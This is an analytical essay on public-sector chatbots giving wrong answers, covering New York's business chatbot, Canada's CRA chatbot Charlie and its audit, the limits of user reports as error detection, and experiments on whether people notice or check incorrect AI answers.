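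The first public tests appeared on 29 March 2024 in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), which The Markup, a non-profit news outlet, published jointly with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. According to the full text, which the website HackerNoon reprinted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), the reporters asked questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. The chatbot replied that a restaurant could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. It said there was no rule about telling staff when their shifts change, although there is one. It also told landlords that they did not have to take tenants who pay with housing vouchers, but refusing them is illegal discrimination in New York except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives.

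Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid charity Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot herself. It told her that a landlord could lock a tenant out and that there was no limit on residential rents. Both answers were wrong, and she considered them errors about the basics of housing policy.

The chatbot's answers also varied. It gave one Markup reporter the correct answer, that landlords must accept vouchers, but when ten of the outlet's staff separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz, a business news site, later asked about tenants on rental assistance and got the right answer. A landlord who got the correct answer had no sign that other landlords were getting the opposite.

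The city warned users that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It also suggested that they use the links provided to check answers, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave no links.

### The tips answer and its source

One answer did come with a source. Quartz reports that when The Markup asked whether a boss could take a cut of workers' tips, the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips," and cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. Quartz asked the chatbot the same question and got a similar answer.

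A small café owner who gets this answer and opens the source, as the city asks, will find a real page on an official site, NYC Business' *Payroll and Tip Reporting*. In August 2026 (the wording may have been different in 2024), the page stated that large food and drink businesses must file Form 8027, which reports payroll and tips to the federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It also stated that workers who get $20 or more a month in tips must report all of them to their employer. These rules are about reporting income, and the page did not cover whether the employer may keep any of the tips.

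The rule she needs is in state employment law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 196-D*, no employer may "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" that an employee receives. The law makes exceptions for coat checks and some banquet charges, and it lets waiters share tips with busboys. Employers can also sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage, which might be why the chatbot answered "yes", though nobody has published the passages it worked from.

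An owner who already knows about the ban will reject the answer, with or without the link. A careful reader who doesn't know about it might notice that the page doesn't support the answer, and keep looking. But the phone number on the page is for the IRS, which handles federal tax, not state employment law. The page could easily reassure other owners. One might reason that workers have to report their tips to the employer because the employer has some claim on them. Another might see that her café is too small for Form 8027, decide that the page doesn't concern her, and still believe the "yes".

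The official page on Tax-Free Childcare contradicted what GOV.UK Chat had told the parent, but the page about tips doesn't address the café owner's question at all. She has to notice the omission and recognise it as a reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. This is harder than comparing two statements, and someone busy running a café may not think of it.

The employer also has less reason to check the answer carefully. Unlike most end users, she gains from the error, at least until someone enforces the law. The same is true of a landlord who turns away a tenant with a voucher. The waiter who loses the money and the tenant who is turned away have the strongest interest in catching these errors, but they never see the chat.

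### A stronger warning, then closure nearly two years later

In the days after the investigation, the city changed the chatbot's page to call the tool "a beta product" that might give inaccurate or incomplete responses. The page also told visitors always to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could.

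Adams kept New York's chatbot online. On 2 April 2024 he promised that the city would fix the problems, and he defended finding them in live use: "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, Associated Press). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible". On 3 April the chatbot was still giving false answers, including that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve customers cheese that a rat had nibbled, as long as it assessed the damage and told them. Almost any user would catch the error about the cheese, but the one about firing is far more dangerous because an employer who knows little about the law might believe it.

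The mayor's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes at first and got better. But a driver soon notices bad directions, while an employer who keeps workers' tips may not learn of the mistake for years, until a worker complains or an inspector visits.

City officials seem to have believed the tool worked. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, who ran the department for small businesses, said it had "garnered trust" and praised it for serving people around the clock without putting them on hold. He also said that government could not risk the kind of chatbot error that had just led to a lawsuit against Air Canada.

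The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would take. It also made visitors accept the tool's limitations before using it. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then decided to shut it down as he looked for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars, which he admitted would not do much for the gap. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had read the press investigation and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

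Journalists found the errors, and their work led to the chatbot's closure almost two years later. The mayor's office mentioned no accuracy measurements or user complaints. There is no sign that the city tried to reach business owners who had received wrong answers, and it may have been unable to, because its stated policy was to delete most chat data within 30 days.

### Charlie and the auditors' six questions

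The Canada Revenue Agency launched Charlie in February 2020 to answer general tax questions. The original version selected its answers from prewritten scripts, according to Escoto, reporting for the Canadian broadcaster CJME. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports, from documents the agency gave Parliament, that by December 2025 people had started over 7 million conversations with Charlie and asked over 18 million questions. Charlie had cost just over C$18 million since 2018–19, mostly in salaries, or about a dollar a question.

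*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, is mainly about the telephone service and gives two paragraphs to a test of the chatbot Charlie. The auditors asked six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other AI tools publicly available online answered five. The auditors added that Charlie's replies tended to be brief and gave little context.

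The National Post's headline over Nardi's article said that the chatbot "is wrong most of the time". Six questions can't establish that. If they are treated as a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's accuracy runs from about 4% to about 78%. For the public tools, which got five out of six right, it runs from about 36% to over 99%, so the two ranges overlap substantially. The agency told Parliament that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" was 70% at one stage, and a chatbot that is right 70% of the time would still get two or fewer out of six about 7% of the time. The six questions also weren't a random sample of what taxpayers ask, because the auditors chose them. The auditors didn't print the questions or describe how the four bad answers failed, which matters because a scripted answer that misses the point is easier to notice than a confident false statement.

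The result is a reason to run a proper test. It is also embarrassing, because a specialised official tool should do better than a general one on its own subject.

### The generative version and what the agency cannot measure

The auditors' score also doesn't apply to the chatbot Canadians use now, which writes its answers with generative AI. Nardi dates the upgrade to November 2025. But the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing that October, shows that a public test version had already answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August. In November the agency expanded the chatbot's coverage from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000.

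The agency reported accuracy of "approximately 90%" in tests before release. It told Parliament that the exact number of correct answers in live use "cannot be precisely determined" without a review of every transcript. That is true, but an estimate from a random sample would be enough. If experts graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found 90% of them accurate, the sampling error would be about two percentage points either way.

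Another part of the Canadian government has done something close to this. Its AI Answers service, which responds to questions about federal programmes, had three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. Experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions, and Canada.ca (2025) reports accuracy of 94% in the first trial, rising to 96.7% in the third. The trials show that grading a large sample is practical, but they don't prove that the tax chatbot could be as accurate, because the government was grading its own product on a modest number of questions.

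The tax agency may well grade samples of the chatbot's answers internally, but it gave Parliament no figure for its accuracy in public use, and there seems to have been no later audit of the generative version. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot took more than 657,000 questions in the 2026 filing season, between 23 February and 30 April. If it was 90% accurate, as in testing, roughly 66,000 of the answers were wrong. The real number could be lower, or much higher if taxpayers phrase their questions less clearly than testers do.

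### Wrong answers from human agents

The same audit contains the best argument against singling out chatbots. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres and asked general questions. Agents answered those on individual taxes accurately only 17% of the time. On these numbers, the chatbot that the press was calling a waste of money was more likely than a trained employee to answer a question about individual taxes correctly.

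The 17% should be read with some caution because it is based on only some of the 167 calls. The others were about benefits and business taxes. The auditors also listened to recordings of real calls, 51 in each area, and the agents did much better on those.

| Share of agents' answers that were accurate | Auditors' test calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls about the caller's own account |
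|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Only about a fifth of real calls are general, so the middle column may represent around ten calls in each area. Some of those callers will have wanted something simple, such as another office's contact details, while the auditors' questions were all about tax. In reply to the audit, the agency said that 167 calls is a small sample and that its own reviewers had found 94% accuracy, mostly on calls about particular accounts. It accepted that general questions were a problem.

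The agents' accuracy with accounts matters for the comparison because agents who can open a caller's file can often see what applies to her, while the chatbot handles only general questions. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, a user can chat live with an agent only after signing in to her online tax account, but many of the recorded callers were calling about trouble with those accounts.

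People with a general question, though, may realistically have no alternative to the chatbot. The agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, and agents answered just over 10 million, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Someone who gets no answer before the filing deadline can also lose money, but she at least knows she still needs one, unlike someone who got a wrong answer and stopped looking.

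No one has yet made the comparison that would settle the matter, which is to put the same questions to agents, the chatbot and the public AI tools, have the same people grade all the answers, and count the callers who never got through. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time on questions that agents get right 17% of the time, moving 100 people from the phone to the chatbot would reduce the wrong answers from 83 to 10. That would be a huge gain even if no user ever checked anything, and withdrawing the chatbot because it isn't perfect would be unreasonable.

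But this argument supports offering the chatbot without showing who should check it. Since 2019 the agency had been reporting accuracy and call quality of over 87% for its agents, and nobody learned how bad the general answers could be until outsiders called with questions. The 90% figure for the chatbot also comes from the agency, so it deserves the same suspicion until someone outside tests it.

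The agency does review what its agents say, and it checked over 132,000 recorded calls in 2024–25. The auditors thought many of these reviews were poor. For example, one reviewer passed a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, when the others were wrong. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, against 45% for keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly. Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that this "does not encourage a strong commitment to quality service" (Hogan, 2025, *Opening Statement before the Standing Committee on Public Accounts*). In one case a reviewer found an inaccuracy but nobody corrected what the caller had been told, which left her as the last check on the answer, as a chatbot user is.

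CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that some experts think the agency should fix its human service first. Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in digital technologies, warned in The Anchor, a small Canadian outlet, that a machine would replicate or amplify the agents' mistakes. That would follow if the chatbot learned from agents' answers. But the agency says the chatbot works from published web pages, so the agents' errors need not carry over, though a badly written page could lead both agents and the chatbot to give wrong answers.

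A chatbot's errors may be harder for users to notice than an equal number of human errors. Human agents presumably make different mistakes, so someone who calls twice may hear two different answers and realise that something is wrong. When ten people at The Markup asked New York's chatbot about vouchers, they all got the same wrong answer. The audit didn't examine whether agents repeat each other's errors, though staff who share a faulty manual probably do.

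### Why many users did not add up to a monitor

Even if thousands of people use a chatbot, the city may not hear about its mistakes. New York had a feedback form and a pop-up that encouraged visitors to report inaccuracies. At least one business owner noticed errors and told Andrew Rigie, the head of a restaurant trade association. Rigie had also seen some, and he spoke about them when The Markup contacted him. After five months of public use, the chatbot was still wrong about cash, tips and vouchers.

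Each user sees only one or a few answers and seldom knows the rules well enough to recognise a false one. If she acts on an error, the consequences may come much later, fall on someone else, or never be traced back to the chat. If she does notice the error, reporting it takes time and mainly helps strangers.

Under the illustrative starting values used earlier for the residual error rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 answers are wrong, and users recognise 150 of those errors. If one in twenty of those users reports the error, the city receives seven or eight reports, scattered across dozens of subjects and mixed with complaints about correct answers that people disliked. An expert who graded 200 random answers would expect to find about 20 errors.

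More users would mean more reports, but only of errors that users can recognise. If almost no café owner knows the law on tips, even ten thousand of them will report few wrong answers about it. A deployer that relies on reports will therefore hear mostly about obvious mistakes, such as the answer about the rat and the cheese, and may take the lack of other reports as a sign that the other answers are correct.

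Figures from Canada's telephone service, where human agents answer, give a rough idea of how many wrong answers lead to complaints. Agents took about 10.4 million calls in 2024–25, and the contact centres' service drew 4,104 complaints, or about one for every 2,500 calls. About 2 million of the calls were probably general enquiries. If even one in ten of those callers got a wrong answer, and the auditors' results suggest that more did, there were about fifty wrong answers for every complaint of any kind. The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, based on surveys covering less than 2% of answered calls.

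Unlike users, the reporters and auditors chose questions whose answers they could establish independently, and they didn't need the chatbots' help. The Markup asked the same question repeatedly, consulted specialists and published what it found, which put pressure on the city that a user's one-star rating could not.

Some of this is inference, because New York doesn't appear to have published how many reports came through its form. Users may have flagged the tips answer many times and the city may have failed to act. In that case the deployer would be at fault, and users would deserve more credit than they get here. It is also unclear how much harm the errors did. The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information, and the city maintained that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers.

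Adams was partly right that live use reveals problems, because real users ask things that no tester would think of. But those problems come to light when someone who knows the rules reads the record of questions and answers. New York said it would review users' questions to improve the answers. Its staff could have read the chatbot's replies about tips at any time in those five months, without waiting for a café owner to realize she had been misinformed.

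## Experiments on whether people notice wrong answers

A user who does not check an answer elsewhere can catch an error only if something about the answer looks wrong to her. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and they almost never decline to answer questions about public services. Researchers have measured how well ordinary people notice wrong answers, mostly using trivia, medical and legal questions. The participants generally lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves, as do most people who ask about benefits.

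### How much answers about public services vary

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, worked with researchers at NASA to build CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions for testing language models on British government services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe copying the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and having a language model write questions and expected answers from each one. The questions are written as if by invented people of different ages, incomes and regions, and imitate the phrasing of posts on online forums, mainly Reddit. Three reviewers checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs.

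The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four versions of ChatGPT. A small language model, itself one of the eleven tested, split each answer into single claims and compared them with the expected answer. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R), so it is close to 1 only when both precision and recall are high. The results for six of the eleven models follow.

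| Model | Median score | Mean score | Standard deviation | Extra claims per answer | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.923 | 0.873 | 0.183 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.815 | 0.226 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.857 | 0.745 | 0.269 | 5.7 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.923 | 0.847 | 0.217 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.320 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
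| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.956 | 0.810 | 0.329 | 14.2 | 0.2% |

Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored about 0.96 or more, but the mean was 0.81, so a minority must have scored very badly. For example, the figures would be similar if six in every seven answers scored 0.95 and the seventh scored zero. A low score doesn't always mean a false answer, because a true claim that the expected answer omits also counts against the model. Someone who asks one question a year sees only one answer and can't tell whether it is one of the low-scoring ones.

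The models rarely declined to answer. The software that detected refusals misclassified about 1 in 150 proper answers as refusals, so most of the rates in the last column could be measurement error. GOV.UK Chat, by comparison, leaves about 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered, so a deployer can evidently build a system that declines more often. The Open Data Institute concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" on these subjects. That is probably right when the user can get help elsewhere, but it may not hold for someone with a deadline the next day and no adviser to call.

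The answers were also long, with between 5 and 17 more claims on average than the expected answers. The longest included tables and repeated or loosely related information. Readers might miss a disqualifying condition in answers this long, but the researchers did not test whether they missed anything. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers to copy, six models wrote less, and five of those six scored slightly lower.

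The benchmark is weakest on omissions, which matter most here. Suppose the expected answer about Tax-Free Childcare contains ten facts, one of which is the income limit. A model that makes twelve claims, all restating the other nine facts, scores 1 on both precision and recall without mentioning the limit, because recall counts supported claims rather than facts covered.

The synthetic questions are another weakness, since each was written from a page that contains the answer, while real people ask questions that no single page answers or that rest on a misunderstanding. Majithia and colleagues left search-augmented answering to future work, so the models apparently relied on what they had learned in training. These scores therefore don't apply to GOV.UK Chat and America.gov, which fetch official text before answering.

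### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge from an answer's wording whether it is right. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and were right on 55% and 50% of them, respectively. A version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions and was right on 63%.

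Participants thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Some of this overestimation may be reasonable, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, and someone used to good answers would guess too high. But participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one a higher probability only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations didn't include it.

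In the multiple-choice tests, participants then chose an answer themselves, and they chose the AI's 82% of the time. Overruling the AI slightly lowered their accuracy, since they were right on 33% of those questions and the AI was right on 39%.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that people reading a long answer about benefits may take its length as a sign of quality, though it doesn't prove that they overlook the key condition.

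The medical evidence in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* is similar, though weaker than the paper's title suggests. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors graded the AI's answers and put 44% of them in a "low accuracy" group. Members of the public then rated ten answers each, without knowing who had written them. The ratings below come from 96 people and use scales of 1 to 5, except in the first column.

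| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice | Would look for more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.94 |

People accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid. They rated these answers a little below the good ones, but the differences in the last two columns were not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that worse answers led more people to look elsewhere. However, low-accuracy answers were not always wrong, since the group included answers that one doctor approved and the other three marked "maybe". Participants were also imagining themselves as the patient, and a real patient knows more about her symptoms and has more reason to worry.

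On legal questions, people may prefer the AI's advice to a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed British participants 18 cases about traffic, planning and property, with advice from either ChatGPT-4o or a specialist lawyer. The 50 who were not told the source rated their willingness to act on the advice at an average of 7.23 out of 9 for ChatGPT and 6.74 for the lawyers. A repeat with 78 new people found a smaller gap in the same direction. Another 110 people tried to tell which texts came from lawyers and did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. ChatGPT's advice was shorter on average, so length can't explain the preference, but its language was more complex.

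The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, so their results don't show whether the preference is harmful, but one of their cases shows how it could be. Someone building a fence said the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a person with an ordinary house who followed ChatGPT's advice would give up a fence she was entitled to build. The answer would have looked sensible to her because ChatGPT had accepted her account of the law.

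Actual knowledge of the subject seems to help people notice wrong answers. In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), people tried a chatbot that explains insurance contracts in Quebec. Most trusted it, and the more knowledgeable participants were the ones who identified significant errors, including an exclusion it had invented for the standard car policy. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, however, people who rated their own expertise highly were not measurably better at judging the AI.

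### What people do when they are free to check

Most of these experiments asked people to judge an answer from the page alone, but a user at home can check other sources. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people each answered six factual questions alongside a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat. The chatbot's answer was the malaria mosquito, which a careful reader might reject because a species is not a single animal.

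Participants still followed wrong answers even when they could use the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. People were apparently not much more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, which is a serious problem for a safeguard that relies on checking.

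The chatbot's tone also affected how often people agreed with its wrong answers. Roughly half the participants got a version with a warm conversational style, and they did so more often than the rest. A friendly tone is pleasant for someone worried about money, but it may make them less likely to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

The stakes in the experiment were low. Participants earned 10p for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend time checking carefully. People would presumably check an answer about tax more often than one about tigers. Still, the chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than an official one should be, and some participants never felt the need to question it.

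### Warnings and labels

GOV.UK Chat's designers found that a general warning can change what people believe. But a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help users identify which ones to doubt. It might make them check more, or just trust everything a little less.

Experiments with labels give some indication of which is more likely. A label that names the source is milder than a warning, but like a warning it describes the system rather than the particular answer. Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled medical answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, whatever their real source. The labels had little effect overall. Correctly labelling the AI's answers "AI" rather than "doctor" reduced people's trust in the good answers but did not detectably reduce their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

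In the legal study, knowing that ChatGPT had written a piece of advice didn't make participants less willing to act on it. Those who knew rated their willingness at 7.42, compared with 7.23 among those who didn't. Schneiders and colleagues add that a disclaimer works only if people read it, understand it and act on it, and that people rarely read online terms.

Both studies measured ratings, so they can't show whether a label changes how often people open a source. A stronger warning, placed beside the answer and specific to its subject, might do better. For example, "This answer does not take account of your other income" would give the parent at the £100,000 limit something to look up, but the system would have to detect what was missing.

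### Stated uncertainty

A system can instead vary its wording with its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by having the AI open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were less confident in the AI's answers when the wording was more doubtful, and the effect was strong and consistent across all three models.

It also fell when the AI's answers were right. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The AI correctly chose velocity, but in the doubtful version it added that it was not completely sure because the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who acted on that doubt would have rejected a correct answer.

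The wording helps when it matches the system's real chances of being right. The researchers estimated this effect by keeping only the ratings where the phrase a participant saw happened to fit the AI's internal probability. In this simulation, people's confidence came closer to the true accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

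This result is more encouraging for a public service than it sounds, because stated uncertainty could work well as a trigger for referring the user to a person, if there is someone to telephone.

It is difficult to make a chatbot's wording match how likely its answer is to be right. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A chatbot that expressed this confidence directly would reassure people about difficult questions, where it makes more mistakes, and raise needless doubts about simple ones. Retrieval adds another problem, because a model that has fetched the wrong passage may be rightly confident that its answer agrees with that passage. GOV.UK Chat could have been fully confident about the childcare rules if the search had missed the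 income limit.

In a 2024 trial by Kim and colleagues that was closer to real use, participants answered medical questions with a chatbot that sometimes expressed uncertainty, and they could consult other sources. According to a summary by Yazan and colleagues, people who had the chatbot checked facts significantly less than people without AI. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but overall accuracy was still lower than in the group without AI.

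### Source links and prompts to check

Source links make checking easier and probably help sometimes, but experiments on free web access suggest some limits. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who ask a second chatbot may simply be better at such questions. Searching can also strengthen a mistake if it leads to poor material. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true.

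A link to an official page avoids that danger, since the page is usually right, but the user still has to find the relevant sentence and notice any mismatch. The citations in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) help with this by highlighting inconsistencies between a chatbot's claim and the data analysis behind it. A government chatbot could do something similar with its source pages, although a system that can reliably detect a mismatch might as well correct the answer before anyone sees it.

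A prompt to check, such as a message asking the user to open the source before continuing, directly targets the habit that Yazan and colleagues observed and might reach people who never check. But it would appear on right answers as well as wrong ones, and if 90% of answers are right, nine out of ten checks will confirm what the user already believed. People may soon learn to dismiss the prompt without checking.

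Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose work Steyvers and colleagues cite, reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an answer ("cognitive forcing") can reduce overreliance in other settings where AI assists a decision. Green similarly suggests that people should make a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's. This suits a caseworker, who can form a view of the case, but a parent who asks whether a scheme has an income limit could only guess.

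A better prompt might ask users about their circumstances instead of about the answer. For example, the parent at the £100,000 limit needed to be asked about other income. The experiments here did not test prompts of this kind.

All these remedies can also make people more likely to reject correct answers. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Checking a correct answer wastes only time, but a claimant who disbelieves a correct "yes" and never applies loses the benefit, as does one who believes a false "no". If a trial counts only the wrong answers people accept, a warning that frightens people into rejecting correct answers could look successful.

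### Whether better models solve the problem

Most of these experiments used old models. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that current systems would not, so a reader might reasonably ask why it matters whether people can spot those mistakes.

The argument is largely right about total harm. If users catch 15% of wrong answers, as in the earlier illustration of the residual error rate, then removing more than 15% of the errors means users will accept fewer wrong answers, even if everyone stops checking. A government that can halve its chatbot's errors should do so without worrying that people will become complacent.

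A common concern is that rarer errors are more dangerous because people stop looking for them. *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* raises this concern about its insurance chatbot, which users might overtrust because it is generally helpful. These studies offer only indirect evidence about lay users of chatbots. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who already trusted chatbots checked less, and a long run of good answers would presumably build such trust. But the same experiment also gives a reason to doubt the concern. If checking depends mostly on the person and hardly on the answer, people who always check may keep doing so as the system improves, and people who never check cannot check any less. None of these experiments tested the concern directly by varying how often a chatbot was wrong over weeks of use and recording how often people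 checked it.

A better-supported concern is that low-scoring answers persist even as the typical answer improves. In the CitizenQuery-UK results, ChatGPT's median score rose from 0.927 for version 4o to 0.956 for version 5.2, but the spread of scores did not shrink. This comparison is fairly rough because it used only 500 questions for each version.

Questions with several conditions are still hard for newer models. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models on 240 simulated conversations in which a person needs a referral to social services. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, recommended exactly the right services in 67.5% of cases. GPT-5.4 included all of the person's requirements correctly in its search 38.75% of the time, and no model did better. This standard is strict, since one missing requirement counts as a failure, and the right services often came up anyway. But if a user says she has no identity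 documents and the search ignores this, she may still receive a list of real services. She cannot see the mistake from the list, and may find out only when she arrives and is asked for her passport.

Better models may also change what people use them for. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and people then ask it five times as many questions, the number of wrong answers stays the same. That could still be a good outcome if the extra questions would otherwise have gone to a worse source or to nobody, but it would be a bad one if people had previously taken them to an adviser who got them right.

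Deployers could use their own records to check for complacency by comparing how often people opened a source for the same kinds of question before and after each improvement in accuracy.

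## The Oxford trial of chatbots for medical decisions by the public

In most of the experiments on wrong answers, researchers wrote the questions and participants only judged the replies. People with their own problems also have to write the questions, and they may leave out the most important fact. A trial led by researchers at Oxford tested the whole exchange, from the first message to the decision about what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people who consulted a large language model (LLM) chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their usual methods, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

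### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten cases of the kind people face at home, from a common cold to gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding on the brain. Each case described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so that participants had to pick out what mattered. The doctors revised each case until they agreed on a single correct level of care out of five: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each case might involve.

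Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two cases each, as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or no chatbot. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers, so its design is the closest of the three to an official chatbot that fetches government pages. People without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

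Participants said which health service they needed and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers marked the second answer correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and they did not penalize wrong guesses. They also gave each model the full text of the cases and asked it the same two questions directly.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
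|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | no more than 34.5% | no more than 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | significantly more, up to about 48% | no significant difference |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If chatbot users named one at most 34.5% of the time, the estimated rate for people without a chatbot is at most about 48%. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices about care were right, compared with 20% for guessing. People tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, with or without a chatbot.

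The explanation that the chatbots had the right answers and users got in the way fits the first column much better than the second. Even with the doctors' full text, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who described everything and followed the advice would still often have gone to the wrong place. The models' solo scores also make them look better than they would in practice, because no real patient starts with a tidy account of her symptoms written by three doctors.

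People who used GPT-4o were more likely than those in the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

### Where the information got lost

The researchers searched the conversations for conditions on the doctors' list and found at least one in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The same models had named a listed condition more than 90% of the time when given the full text, so roughly a quarter of conversations lacked a useful suggestion that the model would have made with the full text.

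Participants also left out relevant conditions that had appeared on screen. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition came up in about 66% of conversations, but no more than 34.5% of final answers included one, so this happened in at least 31 cases out of 100. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users named the fewest on average.

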